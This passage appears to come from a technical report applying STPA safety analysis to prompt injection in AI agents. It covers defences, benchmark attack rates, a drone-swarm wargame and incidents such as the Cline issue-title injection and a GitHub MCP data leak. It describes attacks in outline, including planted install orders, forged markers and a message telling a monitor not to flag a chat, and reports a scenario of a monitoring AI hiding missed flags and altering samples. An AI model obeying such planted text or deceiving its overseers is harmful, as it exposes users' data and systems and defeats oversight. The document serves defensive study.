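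Programs mark roles by putting special tokens or ordinary words around each piece of text, but these markers are also tokens in the sequence. The model's calculation still lets the text inside an email's markers influence what the model writes next, because otherwise the model couldn't summarize the email. Markers have an effect only because the model learned in training to respond differently to the text they enclose. An ordinary processor, by contrast, can block code from running in memory that the operating system has marked as data.

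Markers that separate data from instructions can fail in two ways. An attacker may forge one, for instance by writing text in an email that looks like the end of the email and the start of a new request from the user. Or the model may follow the email's instructions even though the marker is genuine. Developers can prevent forgery by reserving marker tokens that outside text can never contain, but the model may still follow instructions in text that is correctly marked as data.

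### Telephone tones and database queries

American telephone exchanges had a similar problem in the 1960s, because they took commands from tones on the same line that carried callers' voices. Bruce Schneier's essay *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) describes how playing a 2,600 hertz tone into a pay phone gave the caller free calls. The hacker John Draper found that a toy whistle from a cereal box made the right sound. AT&T changed the tones, made them more complicated or tried to keep them secret, but could not stop such tricks altogether. Signaling System 7, a 1980s standard, solved the problem by putting the commands on a separate channel, where whistling had no effect. CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer emergency response team, also compares language models with the old network and uses the engineers' term for its design, in-band signalling.

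STPA allows commands and feedback to share a channel if the receiver can tell them apart. Old telephone exchanges recognized commands by their pitch, which failed because callers could produce the same pitch.

Programmers solved a version of this problem in databases. A website might take the name a visitor enters and paste it into a command in SQL, the usual language for querying databases. A visitor who enters part of a command instead of a name can then read or change the whole database. With a parameterised query, the programmer writes the command in advance with a gap for the name, and the program sends the name separately. The database then treats the visitor's input as a value, even if it reads like a command.

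In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that this remedy does not carry over to language models. A database stores or compares data in different operations from those that carry out instructions, so engineers can keep the two apart. A language model has only one operation, predicting the next token. Developers can train it to prioritise instructions, or highlight which text is data, but they are adding a distinction that the technology lacks. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries can eliminate SQL injection.

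Schneier expected a researcher to eventually find a way to separate the two paths. He also pointed out that mixing them is useful, because people want a model to change what it does based on what it reads.

David C's argument shows that current models have no enforced boundary between instructions and data. A well-trained model may still respect the distinction, and experiments can measure how often it does.

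### The separation score

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) give an example of the failure without an attacker in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* They set up Microsoft's Phi-3 model as an email client and told it to summarize the user's emails but never act on requests inside them. One email, about a team-building event, asked the reader to confirm receipt with a reply headed "Confirm". The model issued the call to send that reply.

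To measure the problem, they describe a model as a function *g* with two inputs, an instruction and some data. They take a task *s*, a piece of data *d* and a probe *x*, which is a short extra instruction unrelated to the task. They then compare what the model does when the probe is in the data with what it does when the probe is in the instruction:

- *separation* = average of D( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) )

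D measures how much the two output distributions differ, and the average is over many combinations of task, data and probe. A model that just joined its inputs would receive the same text, *s* + *x* + *d*, both times, so its separation would be zero. An agent's model differs only in that the program adds markers to its input, so any separation depends on how the model has learned to respond to them.

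Nobody can list all the outputs a model might produce, so Zverev and colleagues also define a score that they can calculate. Each probe comes with a witness, a word that is very likely to appear if the model carries out the probe and very unlikely to appear otherwise. In one case the task is to judge the sentiment of a paragraph about a disappointing product launch, and the probe asks for the name of a group of crows. The witness is "murder". The score is:

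- *score* = (cases where the witness appears with the probe in the instruction, but does not appear with the probe in the data) ÷ (all cases where the witness appears with the probe in the instruction)

Because of the division, a model gets no credit for ignoring a probe it couldn't have carried out. A second measure, utility, is the share of all cases in which the model carries out a probe placed in the instruction.

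The test set has 9,160 cases, built from 100 handwritten probes. The researchers tested nine models, using the system prompt for instructions and the user's message for data. Scores ranged from 13.3% for Phi-3 to 73.2% for a small Google model, Gemma-2B. They then tried three remedies. Averaged over the seven models with public weights, the results were:

| Remedy | Separation | Utility |
|---|---|---|
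| None | 37.5% | 67.8% |
| A prompt that explains which part is data | 52.6% | 62.3% |
| Extra tokens chosen by automatic search | 44.7% | 69.9% |
| Further training | 95.5% | 50.0% |

Further training taught the models to separate data from instructions well, but they then carried out fewer of the instructions they were supposed to follow. For Llama 2, utility fell from 83.3% to 16.5%. Larger models often separated the two less well than smaller models from the same family, perhaps because the larger ones could do the task and answer the probe in the same reply.

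GPT-4 was an exception to the trade-off. With a better prompt, its separation rose from 20.8% to 95.3% and its utility rose too. However, GPT-4 had helped write the test set, which may have given it an advantage. It also still carried out hundreds of probes it should have treated as data.

The scores measured without any remedy are probably too harsh. Developers train models to do what a user's message asks, so a model that answers a question in that message is not clearly making a mistake. The probes are also harmless, and a model that answers a question about crows might still refuse to send someone's files to a stranger. The models are all old now, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The method is still useful because it measures confusion between instructions and data separately from a model's willingness to do harm.

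### What the training remedies change

Developers have tried several ways to build the distinction between data and instructions into models. One is the instruction hierarchy, which Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024. It changes only the model's weights, by training the model to rank the system prompt above the user and to give text returned by tools the lowest priority.

StruQ, which Chen and colleagues published in the same year, also changes the format of the input. It encloses the real instructions in reserved tokens and trains the model to follow only what is inside them. SecAlign, a later method from an overlapping team, changes the training data. Each example has an injected instruction and two answers, one that follows the user and one that follows the injection. Training makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely.

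In *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025), the program rotates the embedding of each data token by 90 degrees before the model's first layer. The word "forward" in an email then has a different embedding from "forward" in a request. The rotation is fixed and adds no learned parameters, but the model needs further training to use it. An attacker can't undo the rotation by typing a fake marker, because the program applies it according to where the text came from.

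The researchers applied ASIDE to six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They trained them on about 52,000 ordinary tasks that included no attacks. For comparison, they trained the same models with special tokens around the data and a prompt explaining the roles. The ASIDE models scored 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher on separation, with little change in utility for most models. On BIPIA, a test of indirect injection, average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% for attacks in text and from 15.3% to 8.8% for attacks in code. On a harder set of attacks, the average fell only from 45.6% to 28.1%. ASIDE did not help every model on every test. The attacks in code succeeded against Llama 2 13B 17.3% of the time with ASIDE and 14.8% without it.

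Two further experiments suggest why the rotation helps. In the first, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell instruction tokens from data tokens using the internal activations of one of the models, Llama 3.1. In the ordinary version, the classifier became reliable only after several layers, so the model was inferring each token's role from context. With ASIDE, the classifier was perfect from the start. In the second experiment, the researchers gave injected text the embeddings of instructions instead of data, leaving everything else unchanged, and the model carried out the injection almost twice as often.

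ASIDE gives the model a reliable signal of where each token came from, but the model still learns from examples how to use that signal, so some attacks succeed. The method also assumes that the program knows in advance which text is data. If a user tells an agent to do what Anna asks in her last email, and a stranger's paragraph is pasted under her request, the program doesn't know in advance which part of the email is data. The experiments covered single exchanges, and Zverev and colleagues leave longer conversations to later work.

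### AgentDojo

AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, tests agents that use tools, so the failures it measures are closer to unsafe control actions than an unexpected word in a reply is. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack account, a bank and a travel agency. There are 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and each environment has several attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment gives 629 security cases.

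In each case, the agent works on the user's task and one of its tools returns text containing the attack. Ordinary code then checks in the simulated environment whether the attacker's goal was met, for instance whether the money was transferred. The benchmark also records how many user tasks the agent completes with and without an attack, so an agent can't score well overall by refusing to do anything.

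Debenedetti and colleagues reported that models from 2024 completed fewer than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. Attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in fewer than 25% of cases, and in 8% when a separate detector screened the tool outputs. These attack success rates come from a few fixed wordings, each used once per case, although other researchers can add new ones. Attackers who adapt to a defence generally succeed much more often than fixed tests suggest.

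### Attack success rates in 2025 and 2026

More recent tests often measure how an attack's success rate rises with the number of attempts. Several figures come from Gray Swan, a security firm that runs public competitions in which people try to make agents follow planted instructions. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the firm's results for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, but the rate rose to 63% with 100 attempts. Competing models such as Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had rates as high as 92%.

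Results also depend heavily on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reported figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from its system card, the safety report Anthropic published for the model in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attack attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, 17.8% of attacks succeeded with a single attempt and 78.6% succeeded within 200 attempts. Safeguards reduced the latter to 57.1%.

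Later models did much better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. In Gray Swan's broader test, attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 5.5, that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test the company reported. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow certain malicious instructions.

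OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports results on a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,810 attacks selected from arenas held earlier that year. The attacks were designed to make agents steal or destroy data, compromise systems or spend money without permission. With safeguards on, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

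| Model and setting | Attempts | Attack success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 1 | 4.7% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 10 | 33.6% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 100 | 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, safeguards on | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
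| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 15 | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan | 15 | 8.5% | OpenAI |

The table doesn't reliably show which company's model is safer, because the attacks and safeguards may differ between companies. Comparisons within one company's results are more reliable, and they show a large improvement during 2026.

OpenAI also reports an internal test in which Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections per query, up from 96.23%. The attacks came from GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, and the company had trained Astra using the same approach. Gray Swan's figure is therefore better evidence of how Astra handles attacks from other sources, but people wrote the arena attacks months before Astra's release, probably without designing them against it.

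In another test, OpenAI gave agents a browsing task and access to a simulated message board containing planted instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed such instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none, although Astra interacted with the board in 27%. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour, so the 52% does not show how often Sol would follow such instructions in normal use.

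### How a small rate grows with repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

- *P*(*n*) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If attempts are independent, one failure doesn't change the chance that the next attempt will fail. For Claude Opus 4.5, *p* was 4.7%, so the chance of resisting one attempt was 95.3%. The chance of resisting ten would be 0.953¹⁰, or about 61.8%, which leaves the attacker a 38.2% chance of success. This is fairly close to the measured rate of 33.6%. For 100 attempts, however, the formula gives 99.2%, and the measured rate was only 63%.

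The likely reason is that some scenarios are harder to attack than others. Attacks may succeed within a few attempts in some scenarios and almost never in others, so an attacker who has failed ten times is probably facing a hard one. The formula treats every scenario as average, so it overestimates the attacker's success. It could also underestimate success if the attacker learns from each failure and has a better chance on the next attempt.

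An average can therefore hide a serious weakness. A success rate of 63% might mean that attackers almost always succeed in about two thirds of the scenarios and almost never in the rest. An attacker who can choose the scenario will choose one where attacks almost always succeed.

### What a low rate means for STPA

Analysts using STPA assume worst-case conditions and look for any context that would make a command unsafe, however unlikely. The tests above were not designed for STPA, but their results can be judged by the same standard. If an agent might send invoices to a stranger because of an instruction in an email, it has an unsafe control action, whether the attack succeeds in 27% of scenarios or 2%.

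A measured attack success rate of zero does not rule out successful attacks. No attack succeeded in the 129 browser scenarios for Opus 5, but even if those scenarios were a random sample of the situations the agent will meet, the true rate could be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence. An attacker will also look for situations that the sample missed.

Engineers often use failure rates for physical parts, where wear in one aircraft's valve is little evidence of wear in the next aircraft's. Copies of a language model have the same weights, so wording that works against one copy may work against many. An attacker can also test the wording privately on their own account before sending it to anyone. For a determined attacker, a low average failure rate mostly indicates how much they will have to search to find an attack that works.

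The rate is more informative about accidents. Nobody worded an old newsletter to make an assistant forward it, so the share of ordinary messages that cause trouble would be a reasonable estimate of the risk. Gray Swan's attacks can't be used for this estimate because people wrote them to succeed. The harmless probes in the separation test are closer to what an analyst would need.

Success rates also help companies plan for attacks. If hostile emails succeeded as often as the attacks in OpenAI's internal test, at a rate of 0.21%, a company whose assistants read 1,000 hostile emails could expect about two successes. This expected number is the same whether or not the emails are independent, but the successes might all come at once if one attacker had found wording that worked.

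Worst-case reasoning is useful here, although a language model can in principle write almost anything, even after a harmless email. An analyst who took this literally would count every tool call as potentially unsafe. This is close to the advice of David C, who tells developers to assume that an injection could do as much damage as giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools. The analysis would still show that an agent that can only read a calendar has far fewer unsafe control actions than one that can also send money. A measured rate can then help the analyst decide which unsafe control actions to deal with first.

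A rate for 15 attempts is also relevant only if something stops the attacker after 15, and a mailbox will normally keep accepting emails. David C suggests logging tool calls, including failed ones, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and their early failures may reveal it. In a control structure, the log would be feedback to an operator, who would also need a command to block the sender or stop the agent. During EchoLeak, the people above Copilot had neither the feedback nor the command. If designers add both, the analyst can examine the operator's command like any other and check, for example, whether it might come too late.

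## Published analyses of a drone swarm and a chat monitor

Few researchers have published an STPA of an agent that watches people who might want to mislead it. A group at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute ran a wargame about such an agent, which supervises surveillance drones. Attackers and defenders both used forms of STPA-Sec. One attack steered a drone without giving it any instruction, and comparing it with an attack that hides a command in feedback makes it easier to see what the command adds. Another group applied STPA to a hypothetical agent that reads suspects' chats.

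### The swarm's control structure

Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026), in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, describe a swarm of drones that watches the perimeter of a military base. An agent between the drones and their human operator lets one person supervise the whole swarm. Sorted into STPA's categories, the signals in their control diagram are:

| Signal | Path | Category |
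|---|---|---|
| Intent | Operator to agent | Command |
| System status, alerts | Agent to operator | Feedback |
| Mission commands | Agent to flight control system | Command |
| Position, status | Flight control system to agent | Feedback |
| Kinematic commands (how to move) | Flight control system to drone | Command |
| Position, status | Drone to flight control system | Feedback |
| Sensor data | Sensors to computer vision model | Feedback |
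| Detections | Computer vision model to agent | Feedback |

The diagram also has a tool server, software that usually passes an agent's tool calls on to other programs. Only the operator gives the agent commands in the diagram. It leaves out people outside the fence, although the drones are there to watch these people, who can influence much of what the agent learns.

The *STPA Handbook* advises analysts to label each arrow with the type of information it carries, such as "wheel speed", and to avoid vague labels such as "status". For a language-model agent, following this advice can reveal a channel that carries both feedback and commands. The label "detections" might mean only a category and a position, such as a person at the north fence. In that case, the words on a sign that someone holds up could not reach the agent. But if the vision model describes scenes in sentences, those words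 might enter the agent's context window. Several attacks in the wargame rely on the model sorting objects into classes, which suggests the narrower meaning. An analyst could check by trying to list every value a detection can take. If detections can contain free text, the list has no end, and the arrow may also carry commands.

### Attackers who use STPA

The defenders, or blue team, followed the usual steps of STPA-Sec and looked for mitigations that would work against many attacks. The attackers, or red team, chose which losses they wanted to cause and worked with incomplete knowledge of the design. They prioritized attacks that would work no matter how engineers had built the swarm, and listed the reconnaissance they would need.

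Without the design, red had no control structure to analyse. To make one, they borrowed a method for designers of new systems from Poh's *A Safety-Driven Framework for Developing System Architectures* (2025). In Poh's example, an air traffic system receives a warning that two aircraft may collide but does nothing because it is busy with other conflicts. Poh uses scenarios like this to derive requirements, such as admitting only as many aircraft as the system can manage. He then works out the responsibilities, commands and feedback that would meet them. The resulting control structure shows the responsibilities but does not yet assign them to components.

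Red reasoned that any such drone system must plan its mission, avoid obstacles, turn the plan into actions, keep the drone stable on its route, and recognise and remember what to report. Blue's design covered all five responsibilities. The teams also listed the same four losses, though blue put death and injury first and red put leaked information first. Their lists of hazards mostly matched, but blue missed the possibility that a drone becomes uncontrollable.

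Red proposed 21 attacks, 20 of them relevant to the system. Blue had not anticipated 11 of the 21, and 10 of the 21 succeeded at least partly. Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec helps defenders anticipate attacks and develop mitigations. The exercise supports this only weakly. Blue anticipated ten attacks, but no team using a different method tried to anticipate them for comparison. The totals also do not show how many of the successful attacks blue had missed, so they cannot show whether anticipating an attack helped to stop it.

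Walsh and colleagues detail three attacks aimed at the same unsafe control action, in which a drone gives no alert although an unidentified person is present. In one, intruders dress as friendly troops. This fails because blue's system identifies friendly troops by printed markers. In another, intruders wear a pattern designed to make the vision model overlook them. Blue had considered training the model on such patterns and processing the images to weaken them, and the recorded outcome is that the attack needs practical testing. This suggests the teams settled the other outcomes by argument rather than by flying drones. If so, "succeeded" probably means that nobody could identify anything in the design that would stop the attack. The results also come from a single exercise, reported by its organisers.

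### Steering a drone without an instruction

The remaining worked example is a decoy. Blue had no mitigation for it, and it succeeded. The drones automatically investigate ambiguous signatures, meaning sensor readings that might or might not indicate a threat. The attack works like this:

1. The attackers create an ambiguous signature away from the place where they plan to enter.
2. The sensors pick it up, and the system comes to believe, correctly, that something unidentified is there.
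3. The system's rule for unidentified things is to investigate, so a drone leaves its planned route.
4. The intruders cross the stretch that the drone would have watched, and no alert follows.

Here every sensor works and the reading is accurate, whereas a forged wheel speed gives a brake controller false information. Comparing sensors would not expose the trick, because something ambiguous really is there. The system misjudges its importance because it has no information that the real threat is elsewhere.

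The attackers have not given the drone a command, even though they have a purpose and could watch the drone to see whether the decoy worked. The decoy is like a lighter held under the thermometer in the handbook's example of a fan that comes on in the heat. The attackers choose when and where the drone investigates, but the designers chose investigation as its response to an ambiguous signature. The attackers can't use such a signature to make the drone land outside the fence or send its video to a stranger, unless the designers had made one of those the response.

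Agents that handle text face the same kind of attack. *SPA* (2026), a paper on agent security, separates attacks that change which tools an agent calls from attacks that only change the values it passes to them. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a supplier's invoice, and an attacker has replaced the account number on it. The agent does exactly what the user asked and pays the attacker. The invoice needs no malicious instruction. The following comparison shows where commands come in:

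| Attack | Is the feedback accurate? | Who chose the kind of action? |
|---|---|---|
| Forged wheel speed | No | The engineers |
| Decoy for a drone | Yes | The engineers |
| Changed account number | No, the account is not the supplier's | The user |
| EchoLeak email | Yes, as a record of what the sender wrote | The attacker |

The decoy and the EchoLeak email both gave the system an accurate report, but the EchoLeak attacker decided what Copilot would do as well as when.

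This also limits what better separation of data and instructions can achieve. A model with a perfect separation score would still investigate the decoy and pay the changed account, because neither attack relies on the model treating data as an instruction. Developers need other defenses against these attacks, such as checking account numbers against a trusted list.

STPA is fairly well suited to finding the decoy, although blue had no mitigation for it. An analyst can start from the missing alert and ask why the sensors would fail to show the intruder, which is Thomas's question about feedback. One answer is that the system had sent the drone elsewhere to investigate. The analyst can take that command back to STPA's third step and write a new unsafe control action: the system sends a drone to investigate when no other drone covers its part of the perimeter. The matching constraint is that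 another drone must cover the gap first.

One attack on Red's list, triggering investigations by two drones at once, might defeat this constraint. Another would overwhelm the operator with alerts from across the swarm. Both exploit the weakness in Poh's air traffic example, where a controller has accurate feedback about a danger but is busy with something else. Poh's remedy is to admit fewer aircraft, which has only a partial equivalent here. The base can limit how many drones leave their routes at the same time, but not how many ambiguous things appear outside its fence.

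### Signs in the surroundings and false alarms in memory

Two entries on red's list clearly target the language model: prompt injection through the physical environment and poisoning the model's memory with false positives. Walsh and colleagues name these attacks without working through them. They had also introduced the exercise by naming malicious prompts as a known weakness of AI systems, and the team could have started from there. The injection's place on the list is therefore little evidence that STPA-Sec leads analysts to this kind of attack.

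*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether written signs can steer machines that use vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. The right words alone were often not enough. When pedestrians were crossing, a driving system correctly stopped despite a sign that read "Proceed", but it drove on when the researchers changed the sign's colours. They therefore searched for effective combinations of wording and appearance. In simulation, their attacks had best success rates of 95.5% for a system that tracks objects from the air, 81.8% for driving and 72.8% for emergency drone landings. On a real robotic vehicle, the best rate was at least 87%.

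The attackers in these tests knew the target model's system prompt and could try out signs on the model beforehand. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a method that does not require querying the target system, and reports success rates of 70% to 98% in simulation. Both studies predate the models that resisted most text injections later in 2026. Tests of those newer models do not show how they would respond to a sign.

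Burbano and colleagues say that their attack works only on systems that understand language, and that simpler vision systems are immune. The swarm's vulnerability to the attack therefore depends largely on whether its "detections" are categories or sentences.

A sign that gives an order can also have limited effects. *CHAI* formally describes an attacker who tries to make the model choose a particular output from a set of possible ones. If the model can only choose to stop or proceed, a sign that reads "Proceed" can do no more than false information that the road is clear. Burbano and colleagues also imagine a police drone that reads a sign while looking for a getaway car, gives up the search, reboots and falls to the ground. This could happen only if the model can order a reboot and the software carries out the order. So an analyst who finds that words can reach a model still has to find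 out what the model's outputs can do.

Memory poisoning is harder to classify. The name suggests that attackers would set off repeated false alarms until the agent's memory recorded, say, that movement near the north gate is harmless. The agent might then ignore a real intruder there. None of the false alarms contains an instruction, and the agent may be right to dismiss each one. But together they change how it interprets later detections, whereas a false wheel speed can't change how the brake controller interprets later readings.

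Human guards can also stop trusting an alarm that keeps going off for no reason. An analyst can treat this loss of trust as a process model that becomes wrong over time. The unsafe control action would be the agent withholding an alert about a person because earlier alerts from the same place were false. Designers could require an alert for every unidentified person, whatever the agent's memory contains, but they would have to accept more false alarms, and the attackers could go back to overwhelming the operator.

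### A monitor for bomb threats

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) includes a table of prompts to help analysts find causes of accidents in systems that contain AI. STAMP is the theory of accidents on which STPA is based. Each row of the table describes a way to lose control, and most rows connect it to a characteristic of AI. In one row, an AI may deceive its overseers by giving false information to the sensors. In another, people may have come to depend on a valuable AI system and deploy it without adequate safety constraints.

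They tried the prompts on a hypothetical case in which an intelligence agency gets legal access to the chats of people it suspects of planning terrorism. An AI agent reads the chats and flags any bomb plot to a human intelligence officer. It also has access to the internet, news feeds and other intelligence, and can recognise euphemisms. The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is an unidentified threat.

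Human overseers are the controller in this analysis, and the AI agent is part of the process they control. The overseers can update the agent or its system prompt, add or remove terms it should flag, and order extra screening. For feedback, they read samples of flagged and unflagged chats and compare the agent's flags with what they learn from other sources about threats. The chats the agent reads are therefore not drawn as feedback to a controller.

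The suspects' messages could also address the agent. A suspect who guessed that a machine was reading the chat could write that the conversation had already been cleared and that the monitor should not flag it. None of the scenarios that Barrett and colleagues derive for this case includes such a message. Three come near it:

- **Coded language:** suspects adopt new code words, the agent's performance drops, and the overseers do not realise it.
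- **Misinformation:** the agent, which has developed a goal of its own to learn more, reads false material online and decides that a certain group is harmless whatever its members say. It then hides the missing flags.
- **Altered samples:** the agent changes the content of conversations so that the overseers think it flagged them correctly.

In the first two cases, outside text affects the agent's decisions, but nobody uses it to give the agent an order. In the third, the agent itself produces the false text.

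The omission is partly deliberate. Barrett and colleagues exclude people inside or outside the system who try to subvert control, and leave the effects of external inputs to later work. They also call their table preliminary and incomplete. Still, excluding hostile people is strange in this case, since the agent's job is to read messages from suspected terrorists. The scenario about coded language does include attackers, but only as people who change how they talk to each other.

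The prompts also direct the analyst mostly to problems with the AI, such as hidden goals or deception, or with the people overseeing it. Their discussion of authentication comes closest to the missing question. Barrett and colleagues write that a controller has to prove its identity before the AI acts on a command, and they imagine an AI that refuses a genuine command by claiming that the controller is an impostor. Considering the reverse case, in which the AI accepts an impostor's command as genuine, would have led them to the suspects' messages.

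The agent's position in the diagram also matters, because STPA examines a controller's inputs in detail. Carlucci and colleagues, whose team shares an author with this study, drew their coding agent as both a controller and a controlled process. The same choice here would have drawn attention to the chats. The overseers' changes to the system prompt and the suspects' messages both reach the model as text in its context window, but Barrett and colleagues' diagram gives no reason to consider them together.

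### The chat monitor with the agent as a controller

An analyst could redraw the case with the agent as a controller whose control action is to flag a conversation. The agent's orders would come from the overseers, and the chats would be feedback. The unsafe control action would be that the agent does not flag a conversation in which people are planning a bombing. Code words are a possible cause under Thomas's question about feedback. The analyst would then use his question about the controller to ask what else in the agent's input could have made it seem right not to flag the chat.

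The suspects might send a message in which they pretend to be writing a film script. This false information may steer the agent without giving it an instruction, and the agent can't ignore all such claims because some people really are writing film scripts. The suspects might instead send the message telling the monitor not to flag the chat. The immediate result would be the same, but an agent that obeys this message might also obey others. The agent has internet access and intelligence data. If it can also send search queries, a message might tell it to put secret information into one, which pretending to write a film script could not achieve.

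The overseers might not notice that a message had suppressed a flag. If they read a random 1% of the unflagged conversations, they would have a 1% chance of seeing any particular one. Their other source of feedback, reports of threats from elsewhere, might arrive only after the bomb had exploded.

However, people rarely write to a monitor they don't know about, so a message that addresses the monitor is good evidence that the sender expects surveillance and wants to avoid it. The overseers could require a separate program to flag every such message it detects, whatever the agent decides. This would treat the sender's order as feedback about the sender, in line with the handbook's test of authority. But suspects who learned of the rule could paste the same message into hundreds of harmless chats and keep the intelligence officers busy, much as the decoy did with the drone.

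## Coding agents that read issues, repositories and their own earlier output

Coding agents read a lot of text written by strangers, and programmers want them to obey some of it. In early 2026 an attacker exploited such an agent at Cline, a company that makes an open-source coding assistant. The attacker put instructions in the title of an issue (a bug report or change request) on GitHub, where Cline keeps its code.

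### The Cline compromise

On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers set up an agent to give new issues a first response. The agent ran Anthropic's Claude whenever someone opened an issue, and it could run shell commands. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue. Adnan Khan explains in *Clinejection* (2026) how an attacker could mention an error in an issue's title and write that the agent had to install a certain package before continuing. Installing the package would run the attacker's code. When Khan tried this on a copy of the project, Claude installed the package every time.

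The agent had few permissions on GitHub, but its job shared a cache (files saved to speed up later jobs) with the job that published Cline's nightly test releases. An attacker's code could plant files in the cache, and the nightly job would then run them with access to Cline's publishing credentials. These credentials also worked for ordinary releases.

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January and followed up three times without getting a proper answer. Khan published the details on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within half an hour. Someone else had probably used the flaw by then. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered a deleted issue from 28 January. Its title closely followed Khan's tests, which had been visible in a public copy of the repository. The person who opened the issue closed it about five minutes later and renamed it "user error".

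Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) reports that, while replacing its credentials, the company also deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry from which programmers install its command-line tool. On 17 February someone used the exposed token to publish a version of the tool that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent. This version stayed up for about eight hours. The security firm StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads (The Hacker News, 2026).

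OSV's security advisory, *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), rates the severity as low. OpenClaw is not malicious, and the release did not affect Cline's editor extensions. Bargury objects to the rating, with some reason, because the same token could have published malware.

STPA's ordinary questions cover part of this. No one acted on Khan's warnings, which is a failure of feedback. After deleting the wrong token, Cline's staff checked a page that showed no active tokens because it did not list the exposed one, and this gave them a false process model. The issue title is harder to classify, because it combined a false claim that the agent needed the package with an order to install it.

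### Private data in a public pull request

*GitHub MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, May 2025) demonstrated a similar attack, using test repositories, on an agent that worked for a single user. The user had one public repository and several private ones, and asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues in the public one. The researchers had planted an issue there requesting information about the repository's author. The agent read the private repositories and put what it found into a public pull request (a proposed change to the code). The pull request revealed the names of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary.

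The agent reached GitHub through GitHub's MCP server, software that lets agents call the site's functions. The server worked as intended, so Invariant Labs argue that GitHub could not fix the problem by patching the server. By default, the chat program, Claude Desktop, asks the user to approve each tool call, but many users choose to always allow them. In STPA's terms, those users still have the authority to stop a call but no longer see it in time to do so.

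GitHub (2025) later began scanning tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as credentials. The scan could stop an agent from leaking a password, but it would probably miss private information such as a salary or a plan to emigrate.

### Why ranking by channel is not enough

One response is the instruction hierarchy, which ranks text by the channel it arrives through. OpenAI trains its models to follow a hierarchy that puts tool output at the bottom. In Invariant's demonstration, the malicious issue arrived as tool output, so a model that followed this ranking perfectly would have ignored the instructions in the issue.

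The ranking would not have helped in the same way at Cline, because the program around the agent pasted the title of the stranger's issue directly into the prompt that contained the developers' instructions. A ranking based only on message type would have given the title the same authority as those instructions.

Instruction files cause a related problem. Many projects have an AGENTS.md file with instructions for coding agents on how to build the software, which tests to run and which style to follow. The Apache Software Foundation also recommends using it for legal and transparency rules, and describes it as the only place where an agent is reliably told what it must not do. An agent that treated the file only as data would be much less useful.

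According to *IH-Benchmark and the Instruction Hierarchy Gap* (2026), a blog post about OpenAI's Codex, the program loads AGENTS.md as a user message but gives the lowest rank to files that the agent opens with its tools. The same sentence can therefore have more authority in AGENTS.md than in a file the agent opens itself. NVIDIA describes how an attacker could exploit this. A malicious software library detects that Codex is running and writes its own AGENTS.md, which orders the agent to add a delay to programs and not to mention the delay in its summaries.

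Ordinary tool output can also contain useful instructions, such as a task list the user has pointed the agent to or a website's request to log in before paying. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 60 tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life, each of which requires the agent to follow at least one helpful third-party instruction. In its tests, almost all of the ten defences either let too many attacks through or blocked too much legitimate work. Some filters could not distinguish helpful instructions from attacks, which made the agents nearly useless.

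Older benchmarks partly hide this drawback. Li and colleagues report that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require an agent to change its plan in response to what it reads, so a defence can do well on AgentDojo by keeping the agent to its original plan. Their comparison of defences used GPT-4o, an old model, so its success rates are weak evidence about current agents. But a current agent would still fail tasks that require a change of plan if it ignored every instruction in tool output.

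Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Identify, Classify, Act*, measured the same trade-off in a small open model, Qwen3-4B. They put helpful and harmful instructions into realistic documents and counted how often the model followed the helpful ones and rejected the harmful ones:

| Training | Harmful instructions rejected | Helpful instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
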